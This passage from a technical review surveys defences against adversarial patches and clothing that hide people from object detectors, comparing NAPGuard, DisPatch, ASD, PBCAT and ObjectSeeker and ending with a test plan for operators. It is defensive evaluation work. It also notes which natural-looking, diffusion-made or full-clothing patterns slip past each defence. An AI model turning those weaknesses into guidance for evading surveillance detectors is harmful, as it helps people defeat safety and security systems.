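If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more kinds of patch should help. NAPGuard (2024) takes this approach, but it recognises some kinds of patch much better than others. *DynamicPAE* (2024), which presents a patch attack, reports that NAPGuard locates GAN patches with an average precision of 66% and DynamicPAE's strongest patches with 95%.

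The accuracy of patch detection also depends on the photographs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard located patches with an average precision of 99.46% on photographs from INRIA, which it was trained on, but only 43% to 58% on four other datasets. It often missed patches on small, distant people or drew its boxes too small.

Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their larger collection. With DM-NAP patches, the average precision for people rose from 71.37 to 85.71, but the training set included DM-NAP patches, so this gain doesn't measure how well NAPGuard handles a new kind of patch. For two attacks they left out of training, the scores rose from about 51 to about 72. Variety in the training patches therefore helps with unfamiliar patches, although neither of those attacks used a diffusion model.

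Locating a patch more accurately does not guarantee that the detector will find the person. On DM-NAP patches, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the patch about twice as well as PAD's, yet the detectors found people more reliably with PAD. A good defence has to disrupt the patch's pattern while leaving enough of the person visible.

### Regenerating the picture with a diffusion model

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, replace suspicious areas instead of deleting them. DisPatch needs no examples of patches, only a diffusion model trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary photographs:

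1. Divide the image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard. Hide the white squares and let the model fill them in, using the black squares as context.
2. Do the same for the black squares, then combine the two results into a fully regenerated image.
3. Measure how much each pixel's colour changed, and smooth these differences over neighbouring pixels.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a little and those that changed a lot.
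5. Replace the second group with their regenerated versions and keep the original pixels everywhere else.

The sorting step always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces something even in a clean image. This does little harm because the replacement is a plausible version of what was there.

The mAP50 scores below come from the INRIA test photographs:

| Detector | Clean | Garish patch | Garish, with DisPatch | GAN patch | GAN, with DisPatch |
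|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 | 51.0 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| DETR | 94.5 | 65.6 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 92.5 |

DisPatch recovered 93% to 98% of the loss caused by the garish patches but only 66% to 77% of the loss caused by the GAN patches. This fits how DisPatch works, because a natural-looking patch probably changes less when the model regenerates it and is therefore harder to separate from the rest of the image.

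A diffusion-made patch could be even harder for DisPatch to handle, since it comes from a model similar to the one DisPatch uses. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues did not test one. DIFFender, which also uses a diffusion model, barely improved the detectors' scores on DM-NAP in the larger benchmark, but it works differently, so its result doesn't show how DisPatch would do.

In a test with a person carrying a garish printed patch about 30 cm square, DisPatch reduced the attack's success rate on YOLOv3 from 99% to 20% indoors and from 80% to 17% in outdoor light. These rates count any detection with a confidence below 0.9 as a successful attack, a strict threshold that makes the patch look stronger against the undefended detector.

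### Blurring areas of strong contrast

Spectral decomposition separates an image into detail at different scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use it to find areas with unusually strong contrast. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), converts the image to shades of grey and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For a block with brightness values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it computes three differences:

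$$D^h=\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\qquad D^v=\frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\qquad D^d=\frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

The strength of the detail is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is zero in a plain area and 0.3 in a block whose left pixels have a brightness of 0.3 and whose right pixels have a brightness of 0.6. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats the calculation at two coarser scales to catch larger patterns.

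Distant people occupy few pixels, and blurring at a coarse scale can erase them. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to blurred at all three scales, and combines the boxes.

The detector itself has had adversarial training, meaning it learned from images altered to fool it, in this case with faint noise over the whole image. Zhang and colleagues intend the blurring to remove strong patterns and the training to resist weak ones. They prove that a faint change to the pixels produces only weak detail at every scale, but their inference that a pattern with weak detail must be a faint change doesn't follow. A gradual change from dark to light across a shirt can be large overall even though neighbouring blocks hardly differ. Natural-looking patterns with soft transitions could therefore escape both the blurring and the training.

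With the full defence, Faster R-CNN scored between 89.62 and 92.67 on five of Hu and colleagues' GAN patches, compared with 96.12 on clean photographs. This agrees with the finding that natural and garish patches have similar fine detail. However, Hu and colleagues made four of the five patches to attack other detectors, and there is no score without the defence for comparison.

### Training the detector on attacked images

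Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, improve the detector itself and add no step before it. Their adversarial training solves two problems at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for a change $\delta$ to the photograph $x$ that gives the detector $f_\theta$ the largest error $L_d$ against the true boxes $y$. The outer part adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error.

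PBCAT trains a detector on images altered in two ways. It adds faint noise over the whole image, limited to 4 of the 255 brightness levels, and a stronger patch at a random place on an object, limited to 64 levels. It divides this patch into 64 pieces and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from objects without one.

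In tests with a garish patch optimised against the trained detector, training on patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4, no better than the 37.3 of an ordinary detector. Adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the sensitive pieces raised it to 77.6.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested natural-looking GAN patches optimised against an ordinary Faster R-CNN. These lowered that detector's score to 54.4, while the PBCAT version scored 86.3. Against T-SEA, a patch attack designed for transfer, the ordinary detector scored 31.7 and the PBCAT version 90.9. PBCAT recovered about 76% of the score lost to the GAN patches and about 92% of the score lost to T-SEA. The team did not test patches made with diffusion models.

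### Masking with a guarantee

ObjectSeeker (2023) is a certified defence, with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects. It masks different parts of the image in turn, runs the detector on each masked copy and combines the results. If one mask covers the whole patch and leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can find the person in that copy. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it applies to patches that resemble leaves or dogs as well as to noise.

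However, the proof usually assumes that the image contains a single patch, and a group of people can easily break that assumption. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues put a patch on every person in the INRIA photographs. ObjectSeeker's average mAP50 over Faster R-CNN and DETR was 49.7, compared with 70.4 for the same detectors without a defence. Against GAN patches on Faster R-CNN, it scored 27.4, compared with 71.3 for the undefended detector.

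Zheng and colleagues got better results with ObjectSeeker under conditions closer to those its proof assumes. With one T-SEA patch, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's score from 32.20 to 69.16, but NutNet and NAPGuard, which offer no guarantee, both raised it above 87.

A mask that covers the entire pattern on an adversarial shirt also covers most of the wearer, so the detector has to recognise a person from a head and legs.

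### The cost on ordinary images

A defence runs on every image, and nearly all of them will contain no patch. Most of these methods hardly affect scores on clean INRIA photographs:

| Defence | Detectors | Clean score without defence | Clean score with defence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | Faster R-CNN | 96.2 | 96.1 | Runs a second detector |
| DisPatch | Average of three | 93.9 | 95.1 | Adds 0.32 seconds per image |
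| ASD with adversarial training | Faster R-CNN | 96.2 | 96.1 | From 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds |
| PBCAT | Faster R-CNN | 96.2 | 95.4 | No extra step |
| ObjectSeeker | Average of two | 95.4 | 90.1 | Runs the detector many times |

DisPatch can process about three images per second on an A100 graphics card, which is fast enough to search recorded footage but too slow to analyze every frame of live video. PAD has good results on natural-looking patches, but it takes about 30 seconds per image in Zheng's tests and more than a minute in Ma's, so it is too slow for live video.

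The loss of accuracy can be greater on more varied photographs. Zhang and colleagues report that ASD lowered a stricter version of mAP from 37.4 to 34.9 on the COCO collection.

Adversarial training is also harder to apply to YOLO detectors. It works best when the detector's backbone has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection, and few YOLO backbones have been. Li, Zhu and colleagues left YOLO out of their tests for this reason. Zhang and colleagues had to replace YOLOv8's backbone, and their adversarially trained version scored only 66.25 on clean INRIA photographs.

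### Attackers who know the defence

The results so far mostly come from patches designed to fool an undefended detector. An adaptive attack optimises the patch with the defence in place, often with very different results. The scores below are for Faster R-CNN. The tiled texture is an abstract pattern repeated over clothing, and AdvCaT is the camouflage described earlier.

| Defence | Garish patch | Tiled texture | AdvCaT camouflage |
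|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ASD alone | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Training on faint noise alone | 55.5 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| ASD with adversarial training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Defences that only find and remove patches fail almost completely against adversarial clothing. Adversarial training helps most, even when the training images contain no clothing attacks. But detectors with the two best defences still miss many people wearing AdvCaT, the most natural-looking pattern in the table.

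Ma, Aldeen and colleagues tested DisPatch against attackers who also try to make the patch survive regeneration. This second goal conflicted with fooling the detector, so the patches became weaker against the undefended detector. YOLOv3 with DisPatch still scored at least 84 on GAN patches and 90 on garish ones. The conflict might be milder for a diffusion-made patch, which already resembles the output of the regeneration model. The researchers tried only one form of adaptive attack, so a stronger one may exist.

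Zheng and colleagues found PAD and DIFFender relatively robust because their complexity or randomness makes it hard to optimise a patch against them. This is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to a well-optimised attack would be, since better optimisation could change the result.

### Patches like those of PG-ECAP

The only diffusion-made patches in these evaluations are from DM-NAP, and they resemble photographs of objects. None of the evaluations includes a PG-ECAP patch or any other diffusion-made pattern of leaves, sand or water. Nobody has shown whether these defences would detect the wearer of the leaf-green shirt.

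AdvCaT is the closest substitute for PG-ECAP, since both cover the clothing with irregular natural colours. AdvCaT's results suggest that adversarial training would help more than removing patches. PG-ECAP's softer colour transitions could make its pattern harder for ASD to find.

### A test plan for someone who runs a detector

The test should use the exact detector, weights, image size and confidence threshold that the system uses. It needs several kinds of clothing and patch, each tested with the defence on and off:

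| Clothing or patch | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, including printed T-shirts and camouflage | Clean accuracy and false alarms |
| A plain grey square | The effect of covering part of the person |
| An unoptimised picture from the same prompt | The effect of an ordinary picture |
| A garish patch | Whether the defence handles the easiest case |
| GAN and DM-NAP patches | Pictures that resemble photographs |
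| PG-ECAP patterns for the site's surroundings | Soft patterns that suit the scene |
| AdvCaT or another full-clothing pattern | Attacks that cover most of the person |

The natural-looking patches must weaken the undefended detector noticeably more than the unoptimised picture does, or the test can't show whether the defence works. At least one kind of patch should be absent from the defence's training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) compared ways of recognising patched images and found that one network worked best on familiar patches and another on unfamiliar ones. Testing only with familiar patches could therefore lead an operator to choose the wrong defence.

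Published patches and the AdvT-shirt-1K photographs are enough for a first round of testing. The second round should use printed clothing and the site's own cameras. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD did well in digital tests but fell behind many other defences on printed patches, because it mistook people for patches. AdvScene can help choose camera positions for flat, rigid patches, but not for clothing.

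The filming should cover:

- every distance at which the system has to detect people, including the furthest
- a full turn of the body, with the results for each angle kept separate
- daylight, shade and the dimmest light in which the system operates
- one patched person alone, and several together
- the camera's normal noise and video compression

Kumar and Agarwal found that adding noise to patched images raised the patches' success rate on the image classifier ResNet-50 from 7% to about 30%. Detectors may respond differently, so the test should compare noisy images with and without a patch.

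For each condition, the operator should record the share of people detected at the system's threshold, average precision, false alarms and processing time. The operator can use the share restored, $R$, to compare patches of different strengths. For video, the operator should also record the longest period without a detection.

The operator should count clips rather than frames as separate trials, and the clips should show different people and places. If the system detects the wearer in all of 30 independent clips, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials). With 100 such clips, the limit is about 3%.

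An independent team with full access to the detector and the defence should also run an adaptive test on digital images in a closed setting. The team should try more than one kind of attack and report the worst result. The operator should repeat the main tests after every update to either the detector or the defence, since two copies of the same detector can respond very differently to the same patch.
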